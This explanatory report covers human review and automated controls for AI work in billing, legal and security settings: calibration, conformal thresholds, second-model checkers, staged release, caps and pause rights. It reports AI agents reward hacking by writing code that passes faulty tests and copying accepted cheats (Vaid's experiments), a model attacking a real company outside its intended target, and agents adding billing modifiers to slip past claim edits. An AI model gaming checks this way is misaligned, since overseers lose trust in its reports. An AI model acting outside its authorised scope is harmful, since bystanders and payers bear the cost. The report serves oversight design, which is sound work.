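The escalation rule works only if the estimates of $p$ are roughly correct. A model is calibrated if its stated chances match what happens, so that about 3% of the items it gives a 3% chance of error are wrong. To test this, the office takes a random sample of finished items, including ones that nobody escalated, groups them by stated chance and has people count the errors. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims:

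| Stated chance of error | Claims | Wrong | Actual error rate | Escalated at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 24 | 4% | No |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 5% | Yes |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% | Yes |

Researchers often summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of items in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{stated}_b-\text{actual}_b\bigr|$$

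The summary figure here is $0.6 \times 3$, or 1.8 percentage points, which looks good even though the software lets through 600 cases that people should have reviewed. The whole gap is in this group, which contains 24 of the 59 errors and has an actual error rate above the threshold. An office should therefore look at the groups near its threshold rather than rely on the summary figure.

Averages can hide even larger calibration errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's behaviour that its average confidence was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. In particular situations, though, its confidence ranged from 38 points below its accuracy to 27 points above. A billing office needs to test calibration separately for each of its main types of claim.

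Recalibration can correct a consistent bias by rescaling the model's stated chances to fit audited results. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) reports that this cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any of the model's answers. Rescaling brings the threshold closer to the actual chance it is meant to represent, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model gave both the same score.

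### What selective prediction and conformal methods guarantee

In selective prediction, software handles the items it is most confident about and leaves the rest to people. Its coverage is the share of items it handles, and its selective risk is the error rate among them. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both, so the software makes fewer errors but people have more items to review. A threshold that kept the error rate low on past items may have done so by luck, so it doesn't guarantee a low rate on new ones.

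Chatrath and colleagues dealt with this by choosing each agent's threshold on 375 cases, freezing it, and testing it on another 375. They assumed that a clinician would resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly, and required the lower 95% confidence limit for the whole system's accuracy to reach 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy working alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet the target, Sonnet 5 had to escalate 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The system built on Sonnet 5 was right this often:

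$$0.704 \times 83.8\% + 0.296 \times 90\% \approx 85.6\%$$

GLM-5.2 appeared to meet the target with 10.9% of cases escalated and a measured accuracy of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower limit of that accuracy estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, and no threshold met the target without escalating every case.

The 90% figure for clinicians is an assumption, and escalated cases are probably harder than average, so an organisation should measure how well its own reviewers handle them. A 76% target would also be far too low for most billing or legal work. Even with Sonnet 5, about 43 of the 264 answers that no clinician would have seen were wrong.

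Conformal risk control chooses the threshold in a way that limits the average rate of some loss. Here the loss is 1 if an item is wrong and goes through without review, and 0 otherwise. Take $n$ randomly chosen items that people have graded, and let $k$ be the number that are wrong but would go through at a given threshold. The office escalates more until:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 covers the case where the next item is also an error that gets through. With 999 graded items and a limit $\alpha$ of 1%, at most nine errors may get through. The chance that the next item is wrong and unreviewed is then no more than 1%, averaged over the samples the office might have drawn.

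This 1% is a share of all items. If the software handles half of 10,000 items, the limit allows 100 unreviewed errors, which is 2% of the items it handles. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method named COIN that limits the error rate among accepted answers directly. The approaches compare as follows:

| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee |
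|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen on past items | Nothing | None |
| Frozen threshold tested on new items | Error rate of the whole system | Holds with a stated confidence, such as 95% |
| Conformal risk control | Share of all items that are wrong and unreviewed | Holds on average |
| COIN | Error rate among accepted answers | Holds with a stated probability |

All the guarantees in the table assume exchangeability, meaning that future items resemble the graded ones closely enough that shuffling the two together would make no difference. In an example of this assumption failing, *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* reports that a related conformal method was well calibrated on patients from the original population, but that its error rates in an outside group deviated from the guaranteed ones.

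The guarantees also apply only to the average error rate across all items. An office can stay within its 1% error limit even when nearly all of one clinic's claims are wrong, if that clinic submits few enough of them.

### When rules change or attackers adapt

Suppose an insurer tightens its criteria for the anaemia code, which appears on 2% of an office's 10,000 daily claims. If the software keeps applying the old criteria, it may get all 200 of those claims wrong without any change in its confidence scores. That would be twice the number of unreviewed errors that the 1% limit allows.

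The office usually knows when a rule will change, so it can escalate every affected claim from that date. To choose a new threshold, it can regrade old claims under the new criteria, which is quicker than waiting for new ones. Diagnosis codes also change every year. Motzfeldt and colleagues designed their system to adapt easily by looking up the current index and guidelines, but a threshold based on last year's codes would still need retesting.

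An attacker who learns which alerts an agent closes with high confidence will try to produce more of them, so attacks will change without warning in ways that defeat the threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) proposes a method for these conditions that keeps adjusting its decisions based on feedback about earlier ones. It would suit a SOC poorly, because the team may not learn for months that an alert it closed was an attack. A SOC can protect itself more simply by escalating every alert that involves its most important systems, however harmless the agent rates it.

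### A fraud agent that never escalated

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, July 2026) tested an AI agent on simulated mobile payments. A conventional classifier had already given each payment a fraud score. Sharma picked 60 payments with middling scores, half of them fraudulent, and had the agent investigate each one. The agent could look up the payment, the classifier's score and main reasons, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

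The agent got 39 of the 60 right and never escalated. Treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud got 43 right. The agent disagreed with the classifier eight times, correcting two mistakes and making six new ones, each with a coherent explanation. In all eight, the classifier had flagged the payment as fraud, and the agent cleared it because it looked more like a legitimate past case.

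After seeing these results, Sharma tried a rule that escalated a case if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent had been wrong about both. The other 58 cases contained the remaining 19 of the agent's 21 errors, and its accuracy on them was 67.2%. Even if a person had decided both escalated cases correctly, the total would have been 41 correct out of 60, two fewer than the classifier got right without human review.

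The test was too small to prove that the agent was worse than the classifier, since a six-to-two split could easily be chance. It also used one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, on deliberately difficult cases. Sharma presents the escalation rule as exploratory because it was tested on the same cases it came from. But with any escalation rule, safety depends on the errors that are not escalated, and the share of escalated items that turn out to be wrong measures only how well reviewers use their time.

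### Tests of deferral in law and medicine

*Commit or Abstain?*, by Demir, reports a larger test, from legal work. The test gave models 5,314 passages from US court opinions and asked which of several holdings each passage cited a case for. None of the listed holdings was correct for 1,670 of the passages, but general language models still picked one in 38% to 86% of those.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of them, chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of passages overall. Demir then accepted its answer only if a much cheaper model agreed, and sent the rest to a person. This cut wrong citations to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 passages, that is 90 fewer wrong citations for 97 more unnecessary reviews, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 1.08 times as bad as an unnecessary review. In a court filing, a wrong citation is far worse than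 an unnecessary review. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

This is good evidence that agreement between models is a useful signal, although a multiple-choice test is more clear-cut than legal research. This also assumes that the person judges the escalated passages correctly.

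Escalation can change how well people work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who diagnosed three conditions, including pneumonia and heart failure. The software could withhold 28 predictions on which its accuracy averaged 10%. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from bad advice but led clinicians to miss more cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites the same pattern in stronger terms, saying that clinicians who were told a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than those who had no model.

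Perhaps the clinicians took the lack of output from the model as a sign that there was little to find. Whatever the reason, an office can't assume that a coder who catches 80% of errors in ordinary work will also catch 80% in escalated claims. To find out, it could plant known errors among the escalated claims.

### Routing by risk or by uncertainty

Many systems escalate the items whose outputs are least certain, which ignores the size of the possible loss. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, reviewing a claim with a 30% chance of a $20 error prevents an expected loss of $4.80. Reviewing a claim with a 4% chance of a $5,000 error prevents an expected loss of $160, but these systems would give it lower priority because its outcome is less uncertain.

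Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of hospital coding. They measured how much each one reduced errors weighted by the payments for the stays in which they occurred:

| Stays reviewed | Random choice | Least confident first | Highest revenue risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 27.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 19.7% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 55.6% | 75.4% |

Choosing stays by confidence was no better than choosing them at random until reviewers covered a large share of the stays. Choosing by revenue risk achieved a 30.2% reduction at the 20% level even when reviewers failed to correct 30% of the errors they saw.

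Some of this advantage comes from the simulation's design, because it ranked stays by an estimate of the same score it used to judge the results. But the ranking also improved ordinary coding accuracy more than the others did, so it found more errors as well as more expensive ones. That may be because the score adds up the risk from every code, which favours long, complicated stays. Those stays probably take longer to review, but the comparison counts stays rather than hours. Chen and colleagues' tests also showed that a code that appears in expensive stays often has no effect on the payment.

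A hospital also has to decide whose losses to count. If $L$ includes only the hospital's lost revenue, an overcharge counts as zero loss and the rule will never escalate it. The software would then correct missed codes but not upcoding, and that design would be evidence of the hospital's reckless disregard. The loss from an overcharge should include repayment, possible penalties and the harm to whoever paid.

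*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a review is worth little if the reviewer can't do anything about the error. On its benchmark, accounting for this made almost no difference to one main measure when reviewers could check 20% of answers, but improved another. The catch rate $a$ in the escalation formula already covers this if the office estimates it separately for different kinds of item. For example, a coder can easily correct a wrong code but may be unable to tell from the record whether an examination took place.

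### Confident errors

Neither ranking finds an error to which the software assigns a probability near zero. If the estimate of $p$ is 0.1% when the truth is 50%, even a $5,000 claim falls below the threshold, and no reviewer sees it. An office that reviews only escalated items cannot discover this, because it never learns how often the rest are wrong.

Retraining a model only on the cases people review can make its confident errors permanent. Coutinho and colleagues describe a French system that sends death certificates with low confidence scores to human coders and then trains the model on their answers. This is a sensible way to improve on hard cases, but the model gets no corrections for the certificates it coded confidently and wrongly.

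Reviewers therefore also have to check some randomly chosen items that the software did not escalate. With 10,000 items a day, the five reviewers might use 700 of their 800 checks on escalated items and 100 on a random selection of the other 9,300. Over 20 working days, they would check 2,000 unescalated items. If 20 of these were wrong, the office could estimate that about 1% of all unescalated items were wrong, or about 93 a day. It could also see which confidence scores and rules the 20 errors came from, and correct its estimates of $p$ for similar items.

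The escalation formula would justify moving these 100 checks to the escalated queue only if the office already knew that its estimates were right. A manager under pressure will still be tempted to move them. Most of the checks find nothing, so they look like a waste by the formula, and reviewers find more errors per hour in the escalated queue.

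## Automated checks, gradual release and reversal

Five reviewers who can properly check 800 of 10,000 items a day leave 9,200 unchecked, however well they choose which ones to review. Software can check some of those before they take effect. For the rest, an organisation can limit the harm a fault does before anyone notices it.

Software can check some kinds of work much more easily than others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts programming, where a program can test the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to check the work. Billing and security fall between the two. In billing, for example, a program can confirm that a diagnosis code exists, but not that the patient had the condition.

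### Fixed checks

A fixed check is ordinary software that compares every item with the same list or rule. In legal work, the obvious fixed check is looking up each citation in court records. Free Law Project's public lookup page looks up only the first citation in any text pasted into it. Hicks explains that a firm has to connect its own software to the project's database to check a whole brief. The firm could then block a filing until every citation has a match or a named lawyer has explained why it has none.

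Lawyers would have to write many such explanations, because lookups often fail over a typo. Sobel, Liu and Park found that roughly 6% of citations in court filings were defective. If the lookup flagged every defective citation and the defects were spread at random, a brief with 20 citations would have a 71% chance of at least one flag. Lawyers who see a flag on most briefs may start dismissing flags without checking them.

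A lookup does not show whether a later court overturned the case. Checking that requires a citator, a database that tracks how later decisions treated each case. Commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Neither a lookup nor a citator checks whether the case supports the argument.

The equivalent in billing is a claim edit. Medicare publishes pairs of procedure codes that a provider should not normally bill for the same patient on the same day, usually because one procedure is part of the other. It also limits quantities, so a claim for two appendix removals on one patient will fail. These edits catch impossible combinations, but they will pass a valid code for a condition the patient never had.

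Providers can also legitimately bypass some paired edits by adding a modifier, a short suffix indicating that the two procedures were separate. The edit cannot verify this. An agent rewarded for accepted claims might learn to add the modifier whenever an edit blocks a claim, so a billing office should count how often the agent does this.

Yock and colleagues gave their coding agent a submission tool that rejects any code the agent never looked up. This still leaves the agent a wide choice, because the models in the study found roughly 28 to 63 candidate codes for every one they submitted, and the tool would have accepted any of them.

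A stricter tool could reduce omissions too. The agent often did not search for the companion codes that injuries need, and the tools did not require it to. The tool could reject a claim with an injury code until the agent has searched the table of external causes. It should require only the search, not the code, because an agent that must supply a place of injury may make one up.

Before a security agent isolates a machine, separate software can confirm which device held the network address at the time of the alert, and reject any target that is on a protected list or outside the organisation. In the 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, a list of permitted addresses enforced by the network would have blocked the attack regardless of the model's reasoning. These checks depend on the organisation's inventory, so a new server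 that nobody has added to the protected list could still be isolated. They also don't establish whether isolating a machine within scope is justified.

### Review by a second model

Finding an unsupported diagnosis or a misused legal case requires reading the source, and a second AI model can do that for every item. Suppose the first system gets 200 of 10,000 items wrong, or 2%. If an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 20 get through, or 0.2% of all items. If the two models have the same weaknesses and the checker misses 60%, 120 get through, or 1.2%.

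Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem has not gone away as models have improved.

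The 60% in this study is not a checker's miss rate. If the checker does the task itself and flags any difference, it misses an error only when it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer:

$$m = P(\text{checker also wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer, given both wrong})$$

If a checker is wrong on half of the items that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the first model's errors, which would be 60 errors in the example. At the same rate of matching answers, the miss rate reaches 60% only if the checker is wrong on every item that the first model got wrong.

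Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even stronger overlap when they tested 15 models without internet access. Models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On the test's 305 multiple-choice questions, a vote among all 15 models was 84.3% accurate (about 48 mistakes), while the best single model was 90.5% accurate (about 29 mistakes). A firm that replaced its best model with the vote would have done worse, although it could still have used disagreement among the models to decide what a person should read.

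In direct tests, the share of problems that checkers miss varies widely. In Demir's test on legal holdings, a second model reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%, so it missed about half of them. Anthropic's automatic classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in its test. In a November 2026 programming experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 attempts to cheat. Cheating code and dangerous commands are probably easier to recognise than a real case cited for slightly the wrong point, so a low miss rate in one kind of work is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

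Checkers can also reject correct work. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. A cheap model that checks an expensive one may therefore cause a lot of unnecessary review.

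Giving the checker different evidence may help more than choosing a different brand of model. For example, a billing checker could receive the patient's record and a list of proposed codes, but not the first agent's explanation. Even the list may lead the checker to search less widely. When Yock and colleagues gave their agent a conventional classifier's predictions, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for fewer codes itself and did worse on rare ones. GPT-5.2, which had searched less to begin with, did better.

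An office can measure its checker's miss rate by running known errors through it. Real errors from the first system are the best test, because invented ones may be too easy to catch. If the checker misses 40 of 100 real errors, its miss rate is about 40%, and the office should plan on that rate.

### Agents that copy accepted mistakes

A check can fail even more badly when agents learn from one another's accepted work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or violate its instructions and cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

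Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. In one experiment with teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was also enough to start the cheating. Of 68 single agents that read it and had an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it.

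Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats left the rest in the shared record with a "rejected" label, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% did so when the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the approval. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others did the same when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning, and 2 when there were two. But in a different experiment, where the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

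The choice of model matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so buyers shouldn't assume that one company's models are always safer.

All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody has shown that billing agents behave the same way, but the conditions also occur in billing. If an agent that assigns billing codes can look up past claims, it may take an insurer's payment as a sign that an unsupported code was acceptable. Marking the affected claims as wrong may not be enough, so an office that finds such a code should move them out of the examples and notes its agents read and into a separate archive for auditors.

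### Trial runs and gradual release

New software should first run beside the old process on the same items, with only the old process's output taking effect. Reviewers should then judge the items on which the two disagree, without knowing which answer came from the new software. If the two disagree on 4% of 10,000 items, reviewers have 400 to judge, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each.

A trial run that compares a model's output with the existing process cannot reveal mistakes that both make. For example, a model trained on an office's old bills may repeat the office's past billing errors. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the items on which the two agree.

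The next step is to release the software to a small share of the work. CrowdStrike had done this for years with new versions of its security software. It installed them on its own machines first, then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the smaller updates that describe new attack behaviour, and one of them caused the July 2024 outage. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file because a stress test in March had succeeded, it trusted its automated checker, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked.

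Those four updates did not show that this one was safe, because none had used the 21st input field that caused the crash. Changes to an AI system's instructions are similar to these small updates. An office might test a new model for months, then change one line of its instructions and apply the change to every claim at once.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company now releases updates first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, or "rings". It waits and collects data before each expansion, and withdraws the update if it finds a problem. It also corrected the faulty checker, wrote tests for every input field and changed the software so that a missing value would no longer crash the computer. These repairs matter as much as the rings because gradual release limits the damage from a fault without removing it.

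CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that customers could now set separate update schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical machines, or keep a system on a fixed version of the content. The software could also detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode. This is the company's own account, and it does not measure how much damage the changes have prevented. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem before releasing it further, about 85,000 would have crashed.

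Crashes are easy to notice. Gradual release does much less against a silent error unless people look harder at the first group. Suppose new coding software wrongly charges 0.5% of patients, and one in 100 of those complains:

| Share released | Claims a day | Wrong bills a day | Average time to first complaint | Wrong bills by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 50 | 2 days | 100 |
| 5% | 500 | 2.5 | 40 days | 100 |

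The office sends 100 wrong bills either way. The small release helps because the five reviewers have time to check all 500 claims. If they catch 80% of errors, they will find about two a day and could stop the release in its first week.

The first group of claims also has to resemble the rest. A random 5% of claims would include only two or three a day from a clinic that submits 0.5% of the volume, and releasing to one cooperative clinic would not test the other clinics' templates. An office can include a few claims from every clinic and template from the start.

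### Caps, delays and rollback

A cap on automated actions limits the damage from a fault that the other checks miss. Suppose a SOC lets its agent isolate no more than 20 machines an hour without approval. If one bad verdict would otherwise isolate 5,000 machines, at a cost of $500 each, the cap reduces the first hour's loss from $2.5 million to $10,000. But the cap will also delay the response to a real attack that spreads to 300 machines, when isolation is urgent. The system should therefore call an analyst who can raise the limit immediately, rather than just drop the remaining actions.

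Billing needs caps on totals as well as on single claims. If only claims above $20,000 go to a person, a $200 overcharge repeated on 50,000 smaller claims will never trigger a review. A limit on growth in the use of any one billing code could catch it.

Where possible, an office should replace an irreversible step with one it can undo. A security agent can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, and a billing office can hold finished claims for a day before sending them. A law firm can finish a brief the day before the deadline, which leaves time to check the cases it cites.

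Rollback restores an earlier version but does not reverse what the faulty version has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, yet many affected computers still needed manual repair. Restoring last month's coding instructions does not correct the claims the office has already sent. The office's rollback plan has to cover both restoring the instructions and correcting those claims, and someone needs to rehearse it. A rehearsal could restore the old version on a test system, process 500 past claims and confirm that the results match the originals.

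An office may not be able to return to manual checking when its automation fails. In the earlier example, checking 10,000 items a day would take more than 62 people, and an office that has kept five cannot bring back the other 57 at short notice. It can return to an older version of the software or let claims wait while people handle the urgent ones. A SOC has less room to delay alerts, so it might stop its agent from taking action but keep using it to sort alerts.

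OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output also stops if the central system itself fails. Stopping on failure is a sensible default for model research and for billing, where a pause does little harm. But if all of a security operations centre's defences stopped when its control system failed, attackers could disable them by attacking that system.

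For most rule-governed work, halting the system takes much less time than noticing the fault. If an office processes 10,000 items a day at an even rate and takes 35 seconds to halt, about four items go through in that time. If it takes 20 days to notice the fault, 200,000 do.

### Who can stop the process

Staff warnings, complaints, unusual statistics and reversed decisions are all reasons to suspect a fault, but they often reach different departments, each of which sees only a few cases. If coders, the complaints desk and the appeals team all record which rule or template produced each item, anyone comparing the records can see when apparently separate problems have the same cause.

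The organisation should decide beforehand how many warnings will trigger action. In the earlier example, a rule wrongly denied 1,000 claims a month but drew only two appeals a month, so a threshold of ten appeals would delay action for five months. It would be reasonable to pause a rule and check the records after two upheld complaints about it.

Any coder, lawyer or analyst should be able to pause the affected rule or template without a manager's permission. Restarting it should require a written decision by someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the volume of work. Someone judged on revenue could easily ignore repeated warnings about a profitable mistake.

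Narrow pauses make this affordable. Suppose a coder suspects a template that produces 50 claims a day. Sending those claims to people costs 2.5 hours a day, or about $83 at $33 an hour. If the coder is right and all 50 are wrong by $200, leaving the template on costs $10,000 a day. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the coder is right exceeds:

$$\frac{\$83}{\$10{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

So the office would save money overall even if only one warning in 100 were correct. Pausing all billing would cost far more, so an office needs stronger evidence before doing that and a manager on call to make the decision.

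### Correcting past items

Stopping a faulty process protects only future items. To find the items already affected, the office needs a record of which versions of the software, instructions and template produced each item, and which documents the software used. Without those records, it may have to search by code or date and read thousands of charts.

Suppose the faulty template was in use for 60 working days and produced 3,000 claims. The office can run all 3,000 through the corrected software and have coders check the claims that change, along with a random sample of those that don't. It should also sample claims from similar templates in case they have the same fault. It should then correct the claims, repay any overpayments and fix false diagnoses in patients' records for everyone affected, including people who never complained.

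A law firm that finds an AI-invented case in a filing has to correct the filing and tell the court and the opponent, then check its other filings made with the same tool. A SOC that finds its agent closed an alert for a bad reason has to reopen the other alerts closed for that reason, which is possible only while the logs exist. If it keeps logs for 90 days and discovers a fault 200 days after it began, it can't reinvestigate alerts from the first 110 days.

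### Replaying the UCHealth rule

UCHealth's alleged overbilling shows how much depends on the choice of control. From November 2017 to March 2021, its hospitals automatically billed the highest emergency level when staff had checked a patient's vital signs often enough. The following estimates assume that the government's account is accurate:

| Control | Could it have caught the rule? | Earliest point |
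|---|---|---|
| Claim edits | No, because the code was valid | Never |
| Rejected claims | Unlikely, because Medicare paid | Probably never |
| Trial run beside coders' own decisions | Probably | Before the first bill |
| Release at one hospital first | Probably, if someone compared it with the others | Within weeks |
| Limit on growth in top-level visits | Probably | Within weeks |
| Staff with power to pause the rule | Yes | First well-founded complaint |
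| Required response to Medicare's outlier reports | Yes, with a check of the records | First report after the rule began |

A language model that read the charts might also have flagged a top-level bill for a sprained ankle, but no suitable model existed in 2017. Such a model would help today only if its instructions left out the vital-signs rule, because a checker applying the same rule would approve every bill.

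The $11.5 million restitution averages about $280,000 a month over the rule's roughly 41 months. At that rate, restitution would have been about $840,000 if UCHealth had stopped after three months. This is only a rough estimate because the restitution was negotiated.

The limit on growth would have worked only with a baseline from before November 2017, because once the rule had been running for a year, its results would have looked normal by UCHealth's own standards. Medicare's reports avoided that problem by comparing UCHealth with other hospitals. Being an outlier does not prove that a hospital's bills are wrong, since its patients may be sicker, but it would have justified reviewing a few dozen charts. If one in ten of those bills had been unsupported, a random sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one unsupported bill.

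### What the controls cost

Delay is often the smallest cost in billing. An office that sends out $1 million of claims a day and holds them for one extra day always has another $1 million outstanding, which costs $60,000 a year at 6% interest. A one-day hold would be a poor choice in security, where a delay of minutes can let an attacker reach more machines.

False stops add up as an office adds checks. If five independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of correct items, together they wrongly stop about 4.9%. At 10,000 mostly correct items a day, that is roughly 490 false stops and more than 24 hours of review, over half of the five reviewers' time. Each new check should catch enough errors to justify the other reviews it displaces. Pausing an item is also less disruptive than cancelling it. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who can resume the work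 after a false alarm. The company tested it by replaying past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. A billing office could likewise test a new check on its own past errors.

Every check also needs maintenance. Diagnosis codes change each year, Medicare updates its paired edits every quarter, and companies often replace servers. An outdated list will block correct work or let errors through, and staff may keep trusting it for a long time.
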